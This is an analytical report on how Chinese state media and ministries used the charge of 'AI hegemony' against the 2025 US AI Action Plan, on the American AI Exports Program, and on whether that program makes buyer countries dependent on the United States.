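# The charge of "AI hegemony" in Chinese state media's response to America's AI Action Plan

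## The American plan, the Chinese word for hegemony, and who speaks for Beijing

In July 2025, Chinese state media accused the United States of "AI hegemony" (AI霸权). On 23 July the White House had published America's AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence and spreading American AI abroad. Within five days, two Chinese state newspapers ran editorials against using AI to maintain hegemony, and China released its own plan in Shanghai, which called for international cooperation. A Chinese ministry made the same accusation a year later. In Chinese political language, hegemony (霸权, *baquan*) means a strong state's domination of others, and the word is always a reproach.

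State media are outlets that the Communist Party or the Chinese state owns. The four that matter most here are People's Daily, the Party's newspaper; Xinhua, the state news agency; China Daily, which publishes in English for foreign readers; and Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under People's Daily. Their authority differs greatly, and a phrase in one of them may be weak evidence of what the government has decided.

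### Late July 2025

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office. The order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Brookings, *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Six months later he presented the plan at a Washington summit and signed three executive orders. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, summarizing them for Chinese readers in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025), wrote that they covered federal procurement, infrastructure and technology exports. The export order set up the American AI Exports Program, through which the government selects and supports full-stack packages of American chips, data centers, models and applications for sale abroad.

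The plan contains more than 90 federal actions under three pillars. Under innovation, the White House wants to cut regulation, encourage open models that anyone can download and modify, and speed up the use of AI in business and government. Under infrastructure, it wants faster permits for data centers and chip factories and a larger electricity grid. Under diplomacy and security, the pillar that concerns foreigners, it wants to export American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, enforce export controls on AI chips more strictly, and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines. The official web page, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, lists 30 headings, of which 23 belong to the two mainly domestic pillars and seven to diplomacy and security, the pillar at issue in the quarrel over hegemony.

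The plan's language is less domestic than its contents. It opens with the claim that the United States is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. On an earlier page of the full text, published by the White House as *Winning the Race* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The aim is older than the wording. Hine and Floridi (2025), in *Winning the AI Race?*, place the plan in a leadership strategy that several administrations have shared, and find that what is new is mostly its domestic culture-war provisions. On the day the plan was published, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that calling publicly for dominance was in tension with asking allies to build on American technology. He added that foreign governments already worried about depending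 on American cloud providers and about Washington using that dependence as leverage.

Beijing's first response was mild. On 24 July an AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the plan, and the spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied in two sentences about sharing the benefits of AI and avoiding confrontation. The word hegemony does not appear in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025*. Global Times was harsher the next day. Its article *美发布“AI行动计划”应对中国竞争* ("US issues 'AI action plan' to meet Chinese competition"; Ni and Wu, 2025) described the plan as full of intent to contain China, but even it described the American goal neutrally, as consolidating "global leadership" (全球领导地位).

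The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on 26 July with a speech by Premier Li Qiang. The conference published China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) the same day, and China proposed a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Shortly before midnight on 27 July, Global Times posted the editorial *“同球共济”为AI治理提供中国方案* (2025), whose title presents the Shanghai proposals as a "Chinese solution" for AI governance. The editorial accused the United States of clinging to a dream of AI hegemony. On 28 July, China Daily's editorial *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) warned against AI as a tool for "maintaining hegemony", in a sentence that named no country.

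The Chinese plan came out only three days after the American one, but officials had almost certainly drafted its 13 points well before they saw the American text. The conference for which they drafted it has run since 2018, and by 24 July Guo could already report that China had invited representatives of more than 40 countries and international organizations. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* pairs the plans as rival visions, which is fair as a comparison of content, but the Chinese plan probably did not originate as a reply. Its presentation could still change in three days, and Global Times used its editorial to set Shanghai against Washington.

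### What 霸权 means

The character 霸 (*ba*) once named the strongest of the feudal lords in ancient China, who led the others by force of arms while a powerless king kept the throne. The Confucian philosopher Mencius contrasted this kind of lord, who uses force under a show of benevolence, with the true king, who rules by virtue. The word still carries that contrast. Modern Chinese uses the same character in 霸道 (overbearing) and 霸凌 (bullying), and in February 2023 the foreign ministry put both next to 霸权 (hegemony) in the title of a report on American conduct. The English title in Kekenet's bilingual text, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), includes only the first of these three charges, hegemony. Adding the suffix 主义 ("-ism") to 霸权 gives 霸权主义, hegemonism, the policy of seeking or keeping hegemony.

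Chinese diplomats began using the term regularly during the Cold War, mainly against the Soviet Union. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, China and the United States declared that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that both opposed any other country's attempt to do so, obviously meaning the Soviet Union. Washington has thus endorsed a text that treats hegemony as wrong. China's 1978 treaty with Japan has a similar clause, and the preamble of the Chinese constitution commits the country to opposing hegemonism. After the Soviet Union collapsed, China kept using the word, mainly against the United States.

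The Chinese word for hegemony kept its meaning when its target changed, according to an essay in Small Wars Journal (2026). The essay argues that the Communist Party judges hegemony by the type of power a state exercises, not the amount, and levels the accusation at a state's foreign policy and interference abroad, whatever its ideology. That would explain how the word could fit a communist rival and then a capitalist one, and how a country as powerful as China can promise never to seek hegemony without promising to stay weak.

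English usage is different. *Hegemony in Chinese*, a 2014 paper on the concept of *ba*, traces the English word to a Latin term for political, economic or military "predominance or leadership", and finds that scholars of international relations have kept close to that sense. They use "hegemon" as a description of a state, whether harsh or generous. A commentator at China-US Focus even classes America's institution-building after the Second World War as a form of hegemony, and names the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure lending, as its closest Chinese parallel. No Chinese official could accept that comparison in translation, because 霸权 would make it an insult. Although the Chinese concept is a moral one, *Hegemony in Chinese* concludes by warning critics of American hegemony that Chinese thought about *ba* offers no escape from the same problems.

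"Dominance" and "leadership" lie somewhere in between. Leadership implies followers who have some choice. Dominance means a commanding position, whether won by building better products or by holding others back. American officials hardly separate the two. Trump's order of January 2025 has "leadership" in its title and "dominance" in its text. In Chinese the difference is hard to miss, and Global Times used the neutral phrase on 25 July before its editorial writers chose the other one two days later.

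Quoting the White House's word "dominance" therefore proves only that the administration wants to be first by a wide margin. The Chinese charge is about conduct, so supporting it requires evidence that the United States uses its position to block other countries' development or take away their freedom to choose. A large market share for American chips and models would not be enough by itself. Denying chips to a rival comes much closer to supporting the charge, and so does pressing allies to do the same.

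### The charge before the American plan

Chinese commentators had a precedent for the accusation they made in July 2025. They cite the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023 at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. In a People's Daily commentary of 14 July 2026, Huan Yu Ping (2026) wrote that China had used the Initiative to oppose AI "as a tool for seeking hegemony".

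The text does not support this. The word hegemony does not appear in the official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and 霸权 does not appear in the Chinese one, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). Hegemony is also absent from the foreign ministry's summary on the day of the announcement, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In the Initiative, China opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese wording is a little sharper because it describes both the obstruction and the disruption as done "maliciously" (恶意), an adverb the translators dropped.

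Anyone who followed chip policy in October 2023 could tell which country was meant. China's main AI governance document therefore already contained the substance of the later charge, and Huan Yu Ping's sentence is a reasonable interpretation of it. But that sentence was written almost three years later, and it wrongly implies that the word "hegemony" comes from the document.

Two other official texts do contain the word. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs tells all countries never to use military AI to start a war or "pursue hegemony". The ministry's February 2023 report on American hegemony is closer to the 2025 charge. One of its five parts is about "technological hegemony" (科技霸权), a phrase that differs from "AI hegemony" by one word. The version that China Daily printed, *US Hegemony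 and Its Perils* (2023), covers most of the issues in the 2025 dispute: American controls on AI and other high-end technologies, more than 1,000 Chinese companies on sanctions lists, and American lobbying of the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chips and related equipment to China. The ministry described technology blocs such as the "chips alliance" as American attempts to "maintain its technological hegemony".

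### Who speaks for Beijing

Alice Miller, a long-time analyst of Chinese leadership politics, told her fellow specialist Michael Swaine that the higher an issuer ranks in the institutional hierarchy, the more authority its comments have, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Foreign readers often overlook these differences and quote any Chinese outlet as "China". Beijing publishes no ranking of issuers, and the middle of the order below is a matter of judgment, but the top and the bottom are clear.

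Leaders' speeches and ministry statements are the most authoritative sources for Beijing's position. The government can be held to a spokesperson's answer, but silence is harder to interpret. The foreign ministry had published a report on American hegemony in 2023, so squeamishness about the word cannot explain why Guo did not use it on 24 July 2025. Trade talks are a likely reason. Negotiators from the two countries were meeting in Sweden by the time of the ministry's *Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025*, where Guo described the results of the Shanghai conference, again without mentioning hegemony. His restraint shows that the government chose not to make the accusation in its own name that week, but we cannot tell from a press transcript whether officials believed it.

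People's Daily ranks next. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it as the Party's official mouthpiece, answering to the propaganda department of the Central Committee. An editorial in the paper's own name represents the Central Committee. Commentaries under pen names that pun on an institution rank a step lower, and Swaine calls them quasi-authoritative. The best-known pen name is Zhong Sheng (钟声, literally "sound of a bell"), which sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the center". The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* traces the name's use in a series of attacks on American tariffs. Huan Yu Ping (寰宇平) is a similar pun that sounds like "world commentary". Such pieces are good evidence of the line the Party wants the public to hear, but they do not commit any ministry to act on it.

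Xinhua is difficult to place because it transmits official documents and also publishes commentary by its own staff. The editor's note in China Daily credits the February 2023 report to Xinhua (*US Hegemony and Its Perils*, 2023), but Transcend, a peace-research site, correctly notes that the foreign ministry released it and the media republished it. The report therefore has the ministry's authority. Xinhua's own commentary is the opinion of a state agency and deserves less weight.

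China Daily's editorials are unsigned and give the paper's view. Because the paper is written for foreigners, its editorials show how Beijing would like its position to sound abroad, which may differ from what officials tell a domestic audience. The careful sentence of 28 July, which names no culprit, fits that purpose.

Global Times belongs to the People's Daily group but finances itself, and it has to attract readers to survive, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”* explains. The same article describes how the paper is used to send deliberately vague signals, which readers suspect reflect official thinking but which officials can disown. A Global Times editorial is therefore evidence of what the authorities will tolerate, and perhaps of what some of them want to try out, but it is weak evidence of what they have decided. The phrase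 "AI hegemony" itself entered the July 2025 dispute through this outlet.

Signed guest columns are the least authoritative. On 30 July, CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, published *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), which praises the proposed cooperation organization. CGTN added an editor's note that the views were the author's and "not necessarily the views of CGTN". The column doesn't bind the broadcaster or the government, but editors at a state outlet chose to publish it, so it falls within the range of permitted opinion.

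## What Chinese official commentary said, from July 2025 to 2026

### July and August 2025

Guo Jiakun's reply on 24 July 2025 was mild, and he came closest to criticism when he spoke against stressing "confrontation and competition" (对抗竞争). Global Times printed the reply the next day in a news report that was otherwise much more hostile. Nearly all of the hostility was about export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Zhou Mi of the commerce ministry's research institute told the paper that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security and violating World Trade Organization rules. The reporters also cited the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, which said the plan barely concealed a threat of tariffs against allies that refused to adopt the American controls.

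The same report described the full-stack export packages without criticism. Zhou mentioned American exports only to compare Biden, who had sorted foreign buyers into tiers, with Trump, who wanted to increase the global influence of American AI by selling more. He saw no difference between them on controls against China.

The word hegemony appeared two days later, in an editorial that Global Times posted late on 27 July. Most of the editorial is about the Shanghai conference, and two sentences describe the American plan. Global Times named one measure, tighter controls on AI chips for China, and said the plan was stuck in zero-sum thinking and in a "fantasy of maintaining AI hegemony by blocking technology" (封锁技术维持AI霸权的幻梦). Hegemony here means withholding technology, and the editorial doesn't mention the export packages that the paper had described on the 25th. Global Times did quote an analysis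 from the American broadcaster CNBC that Washington wanted to build its own camp, but didn't call that hegemony. It also cited American media who thought the United States would lose its lead by insisting on closed models, which is an odd point to raise against a plan that encourages open ones.

China Daily was vaguer on 28 July, blaming only "certain major players" who treat AI as a "game of thrones". All of its complaints were about shutting countries out. The editorial warned against AI as a tool for "maintaining hegemony" directly after appealing for universal access to the technology, and elsewhere it opposed walls, decoupling and an "insular clique".

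The first writer to attack the packages was Harvey Dzodin, a guest columnist and senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. In *Global cooperation key to regulating AI*, published in China Daily on 6 August, Dzodin (2025) called the American plan a "political diatribe against China". He objected that Washington would bundle chips, models and standards for allies while tightening controls on adversaries, which could split world markets, "force countries to choose sides" and weaken common safety rules. He did not use the word hegemony or argue that the buyers would become dependent on the United States.

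The People's Daily commentary of 7 August, *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He Yin, 2025), praises the conference and the Chinese plan without mentioning American policy or hegemony. The English version even includes a photograph of Amazon's cloud computing stand at the conference.

On 15 August Xinhua published *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column by Liang Zheng, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University. Liang (2025) found a "stark contrast" between the two plans and supported this partly by counting words in the Chinese plan, which uses "global" 20 times and "international" 16 times. He gave no matching count for the American plan, and a government can use such words without acting on them. His list of American measures is better evidence. It includes stopping adversaries from free-riding on American innovation, countering the influence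 of particular countries in governance bodies, enforcing controls on computing power and getting allies to follow them, but it omits the export packages. Liang concluded that the "geopolitical undertones are unmistakable", a much milder charge than hegemony.

### Exclusion and dependence

Of these six texts from the summer of 2025, only the two editorials of 27 and 28 July contain the word "hegemony", and both use it in passages about blocking or restricting access. The charge is that the United States stays dominant by denying other countries chips, the machines to make them, or the models that run on them.

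Another possible argument is that the United States stays dominant by selling technology that other countries come to depend on. A country that buys American chips, data centers, models and applications together may find it very expensive to switch suppliers, and Washington or American companies can then change the terms or threaten to cut off service.

People often conflate exclusion and dependence, but they hurt different countries and call for opposite remedies. Exclusion mostly hurts China, and Washington could remedy it by selling more. More sales would worsen dependence, which would mostly hurt third countries. A critic can consistently object to both, since one government can shut out its rival while making its friends dependent on it. But each charge needs its own evidence, because chip controls on China don't prove that a full-stack package makes a buyer in Kenya or Indonesia dependent.

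A handful of web and news searches in Chinese and English found no state-media text from 2025 that applies "AI霸权" to the export program, the obvious target for the dependence argument. Such a text may still exist, because Chinese outlets publish far more than these searches could cover. But in the best-known texts the accusation is clearly aimed at chip controls, and Dzodin criticized the export packages without using the term.

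The idea was already around in Beijing. CICIR is a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security. Its paper *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) appeared in May 2025, two months before the American plan, and described an American strategy of spreading American technology abroad and suppressing Chinese influence over global AI. In July 2026 Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, developed the point at a forum in Beijing. She argued, according to Beijing News's *从芯片到规则，美国想把全球AI生态“一口吃下”* (2026) ("From chips to rules, the US wants to swallow the global AI ecosystem whole"), that Washington wanted control of international standards as well as chips and computing power, and was trying to turn a technical lead into power over the rules.

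Academics discussed the export program by name and applied the dependence argument to it far more directly than the editorials of 2025 had. In 2026 a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai described the program as part of a drift toward a "global licensing system centered on Washington", under which a country might need White House approval to build its own digital infrastructure or train an advanced model. Another Fudan scholar thought that American policy had moved from restricting China's access to technology toward competing for dominance over the whole AI ecosystem. These are scholars' opinions and do not commit any ministry.

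### After the May 2026 summit

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. People's Daily adjusted its tone within weeks. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reported that a June commentary in the paper called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries. The commentary still complained about investment restrictions, chip controls and limits on cloud computing, but it blamed "some people" in the United States, wording that did not necessarily include Trump. It said the world did not want to see an "AI Iron Curtain", but did not say that Washington had already built one.

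Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning made a similar point on 5 June, saying that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). The remark could be a criticism of Washington, but as worded it also applies to China.

Party members read a harsher critique in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, which published an article by Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan's Center for American Studies, on 1 July 2026. *促进全球发展必须破除数字霸权* ("To promote global development, digital hegemony must be broken") (Cai, 2026) set out the most systematic version of the charge. It defined digital hegemony (数字霸权) as a small number of countries using their combined advantages to turn digital capability into a "systemic force for dominating the global order". This definition covers much more than AI, and Cai's examples include phone chips, satellites,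 app stores and social media.

Cai described four supports that strengthen one another. American companies lead in key technologies, from Nvidia's processors to operating systems and large language models. Their platforms extend that lead to foreign markets. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. The platforms also collect data, which improves the technology. Rules and standards entrench the arrangement, for instance when American trade negotiators push for free flows of data and oppose laws that require companies to store data locally.

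She argued that Washington uses this position both to exclude and to create dependence. As examples of exclusion, she cited the American blacklisting of the telecommunications company Huawei, the chip controls, and pressure on the Netherlands to restrict exports of its chipmaking machines. On dependence, she argued that once American platforms are deeply embedded in a country's economy, they weaken its control over its data storage and system updates. Developing countries, she said, end up paying for access to other people's models, supplying users and buying finished products, with little chance to move into more profitable work.

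Cai's argument is strongest where she cites acts of the American government, as with Huawei and the Dutch machines. It is weaker where she relies on market share, which is not in itself coercion. *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translates Party texts, raises a similar objection. It notes that she hardly distinguishes the interests of American companies from those of the American state, despite open friction between Washington and firms such as Anthropic and Nvidia. It nevertheless predicts that her argument will appeal to developing countries because of how Washington has behaved over the past ten years. Even Cai does not mention the American plan or its export program.

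The article appeared six weeks after the summit and was addressed mainly to Chinese officials. Tracking People's Daily takes it as a sign that the system was preparing for a long struggle, whatever the mood between the leaders. Qiushi's editors evidently wanted people to notice the article, since the journal's website republished Cai's definition and her four supports as a separate explainer on 13 July. Two weeks later a ministry made a similar accusation, but nothing in the texts shows that it coordinated with the editors.

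### The distillation dispute

The ministry was reacting to a quarrel over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do it, but American companies object when a competitor does it covertly and on a huge scale, using accounts obtained by fraud. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that the leading American labs complained from early 2026, and that from April the White House issued a policy memorandum, both houses of Congress worked on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint system to counter the practice. On 24 April Guo Jiakun called the American accusations "utterly groundless" and, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), urged Washington to drop its bias.

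The dispute intensified after 16 July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with strong coding abilities. AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) describes the American allegations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform to do this and switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used such servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened financial sanctions and the use of the Entity List, the trade blacklist that Washington had used against Huawei.

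Moonshot denied the claim about K3, telling a Chinese newspaper that the model's performance came from original changes to its architecture. In February, Anthropic had said that it had linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Those figures predate K3 by five months, so they support a general suspicion of Moonshot better than they support the claim about K3.

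China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded to the American accusations and threats on 27 July 2026. A spokesperson said that they had no factual or legal basis, applied double standards, and were "typical acts of artificial intelligence hegemonism" (典型的人工智能霸权主义行径). The ministry also told Washington to correct its "hegemonic thinking" (霸权思维). Global Times had accused the United States of AI hegemony a year earlier, but now a ministry made the accusation in its own name and added the suffix "-ism" (主义), which turns hegemony into a policy. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) dropped the suffix for foreign readers and used the phrase "a typical form of AI hegemony".

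The ministry's accusation was about the threat of sanctions and did not mention America's AI Action Plan or the export program. The Entity List would cut a company off from American chips, software and cloud services, so this is again an argument about exclusion.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out a tension in the ministry's defense of Chinese companies in the note to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but it also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. It noted that the Chinese and American models were released very close together, which would leave little time to copy the newest American model but does not rule out copying an earlier one. It also said that many American companies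 had distilled Chinese models. They probably have, but Chinese developers publish those models for anyone to use, so this is a poor parallel to the use of fraudulent accounts. The ministry made a stronger point when it cited opposition inside the United States, where nearly 200 start-ups had asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

Not all other outlets adopted the ministry's word. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an editorial of 6 August, criticized a "three-pronged containment strategy" against Chinese access to chips, chipmaking and cloud computing, but never mentioned hegemony. It also said that the American lead was narrowing. A narrowing lead is compatible with the Chinese idea of hegemony, which is about conduct more than strength, but it makes the word less persuasive to English readers.

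A few days later the subject shifted to third countries. Reuters had seen a draft State Department letter telling dozens of governments that they could not join a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. In Global Times, *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) quoted Chinese observers who called this a zero-sum maneuver. The newspaper's commentary the next day, *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), referred to a "political iron curtain". This criticism is close to Dzodin's complaint of a year before, but it also connects exclusion with dependence, because Washington would be threatening to shut countries out in order to keep them in its camp.

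### September to November 2026

On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and advised American firms on how to defend themselves. The commerce ministry's reply the next day, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), called the advisory further evidence that Washington was pursuing a "monopoly on computing power" and "technological hegemony" (科技霸权), the phrase from the foreign ministry's 2023 report. The ministry also attacked American AI companies for user agreements that exclude whole regions. The Chinese term for such unfair terms, 霸王条款 (literally "overlord clauses"), shares the character 霸 with the word for hegemony. The ministry claimed that the United States was keeping other countries as well as China from sharing in the benefits of AI. This broadened its argument about exclusion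 but did not make it an argument about dependence. The ministry threatened countermeasures and, in the same paragraph, offered "constructive and professional" talks.

The foreign ministry was gentler that same day. Mao Ning rejected the allegations as smears but said the two countries "should strengthen cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). On 16 September, a week before bilateral talks, People's Daily published a Zhong Sheng commentary that repeated much of the commerce ministry's case and the offer of talks. It accused Washington of "naked double standards" and of seeking a monopoly over the industry, according to AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026).

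On 10 October, the state-run China News Service made the full charge again in a long text whose title accuses the United States of "AI hegemony and digital colonialism", *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (2026). Like Cai, it combines the arguments about exclusion and dependence, but it is about AI throughout. On exclusion, the agency described a "full-chain blockade" running from chips to the weights of large models, the numbers that a model learns in training. It cited the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which limited exports of both, but did not mention that the Trump administration dropped the framework that May. On dependence, it argued that many developing countries' "sovereign AI" projects only look independent. It said that the United States controls the training data, computing power and interface rules, so a project would collapse as soon as Washington turned against it. The agency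 gave no example of a project that had collapsed this way. Its argument closely fits the American AI Exports Program, but its list of American misdeeds does not name the program.

On 16 November, as a new meeting between the two leaders approached, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries would affect the meeting. According to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), she replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

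The leaders' meetings probably explain some of these changes in tone, especially in People's Daily in June, but not all of them. Cai's article came out soon after one summit, and the China News Service text came out about a month before Mao took a question on the next. Who was speaking seems to have mattered at least as much. Foreign ministry spokespeople complained about smears, coercion and exclusive circles throughout. The commerce ministry, which handles trade retaliation, accused Washington of hegemony when American officials threatened or publicly accused Chinese companies. Even on 27 July, the commerce ministry's spokesperson ended by asking Washington to carry out what the two presidents had agreed.

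## How the American export program works and whether it amounts to hegemony

The US Department of Commerce promotes American AI abroad and decides which foreign buyers can get AI chips. It therefore runs the policies behind both the argument that the United States makes other countries dependent on its technology and the argument that it shuts countries out.

### From executive order to 33 packages

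Trump created the program on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the program. That autumn the department asked companies how it should work, with comments due by 28 November, according to *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Steptoe. Applications opened on 1 April 2026 and closed on 30 June. The detailed rules are in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), by the International Trade Administration, Commerce's export-promotion arm.

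Companies apply as a consortium, a team of any size whose members can together supply all five layers of a full-stack package. The layers are hardware (including chips, servers and cloud services), data pipelines and labeling, AI models, security, and applications for a use such as health care or farming. A company with its headquarters in the United States must lead the team, and American subsidiaries of foreign groups do not qualify. A consortium does not need a buyer when it applies, but it names the countries or regions it hopes to sell to, the foreign competition there, and the federal help it wants.

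The program bars companies from any "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, from joining a consortium or working for one as a subcontractor or local partner. The owner of a model must be at least 51% American. A foreign model with open weights can still qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but a Chinese one cannot, whoever runs it. Commerce also expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from American manufacturing, although a proposal that falls short may still succeed.

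Commerce makes an exception for what it calls "National Champion Enterprises", foreign companies that supply the models or most of the hardware in a package for their own country. Under this exception, a French company's models could go into a package for France but not into one for Senegal. Even the French package would need a finding that it served the American national interest.

The Secretary of Commerce selects proposals after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. He uses no points system or quota and approves any eligible proposal he finds to be in the national interest. Commerce told applicants that their case would generally be better where American diplomacy could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. So the program openly aims to win sales away from China.

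Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, about two months later than its timetable implied. The program was by then called the American SI Exports Program, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal, without offering all five layers.

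The companies behind a selected package get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licenses, and priority for federal financing. The financing can come from the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers and guarantees loans; the International Development Finance Corporation, which takes equity stakes and insures against political risk; and the Trade and Development Agency, which pays for feasibility studies. The Commerce Department does not guarantee any of this support, or that the licenses will be granted.

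The November announcement was about sellers, and Stan's report mentions no foreign buyer or price. The largest recent sale with published terms came a week later, outside the program as far as the announcement shows. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Only a third would go to Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 were for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. Qatar accepted rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking customers' identities, and American officials will monitor compliance throughout the deal.

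### A worked example: Indonesia

In America's AI Action Plan, the White House says export deals must "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" (quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank IAPS). The Commerce Department's rules for consortia are a little looser, allowing either American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones that suit the buyer's market. The ban on Chinese partners applies to the sellers, and the eligibility rules do not stop a buyer from using Chinese technology elsewhere.

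Suppose the Indonesian government bought the package from Salesforce, an American maker of business software, to run some of its public services. The components are the ones Stan describes. The right-hand column is an estimate of how hard it would be to leave.

| Layer | What Indonesia would use | Could it change supplier later? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | AI agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform | Yes, but it would have to rebuild the agents and retrain staff |
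| Models | Salesforce's xGen models and other companies' models | Fairly easily, within the range that Agentforce offers |
| Data | Informatica's tools for managing data | Yes, if the contract lets Indonesia take its data out in a standard format |
| Security | Access controls and monitoring | Probably only when it changes its cloud provider |
| Hardware and cloud | Salesforce's Hyperforce cloud on American infrastructure | Easily enough to another American provider, but with great difficulty to a non-American one |

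The hardware row matters most. If Indonesia ended the contract, it could rent from another American cloud company. It could also try to buy Nvidia chips and run its own data center, but since November 2026 sellers have needed an American license to send advanced chips to Indonesia. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, imposed this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorized users. It exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent, as long as those companies report on the chips. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Jakarta without the license an Indonesian competitor would need.

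Chinese chips are the other option, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. In May 2025 the bureau also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law.

Indonesia could thus replace Salesforce, with some trouble, but would find it very hard to do without American hardware. Most of this dependence would exist without the export program. A country that bought Nvidia chips with no consortium and no federal loan would face the same problem when it wanted to switch suppliers.

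### Does the program make countries dependent?

American officials have supplied some of the evidence for the charge. Trump's order aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Officials who believe that Chinese AI makes its buyers dependent cannot easily deny that American AI does the same. They can reply that depending on the United States is safer because it is more trustworthy, but Chinese officials would say the same of China. The Action Plan also offers the full stack to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", which makes the purchase sound like a political commitment.

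Western specialists such as Chilukuri of CNAS have had similar worries. The Fudan paper that described a "global licensing system centered on Washington" went further. The November rule supports that description in one respect, because five more countries now need Washington's permission before their own companies can import advanced chips. But the same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide and which Washington never enforced. The system is much smaller than the one the previous administration planned.

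Clear cases of Washington using such leverage against a customer are rare. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The case shows why governments worry, but it involved one sanctioned official and an ordinary email service.

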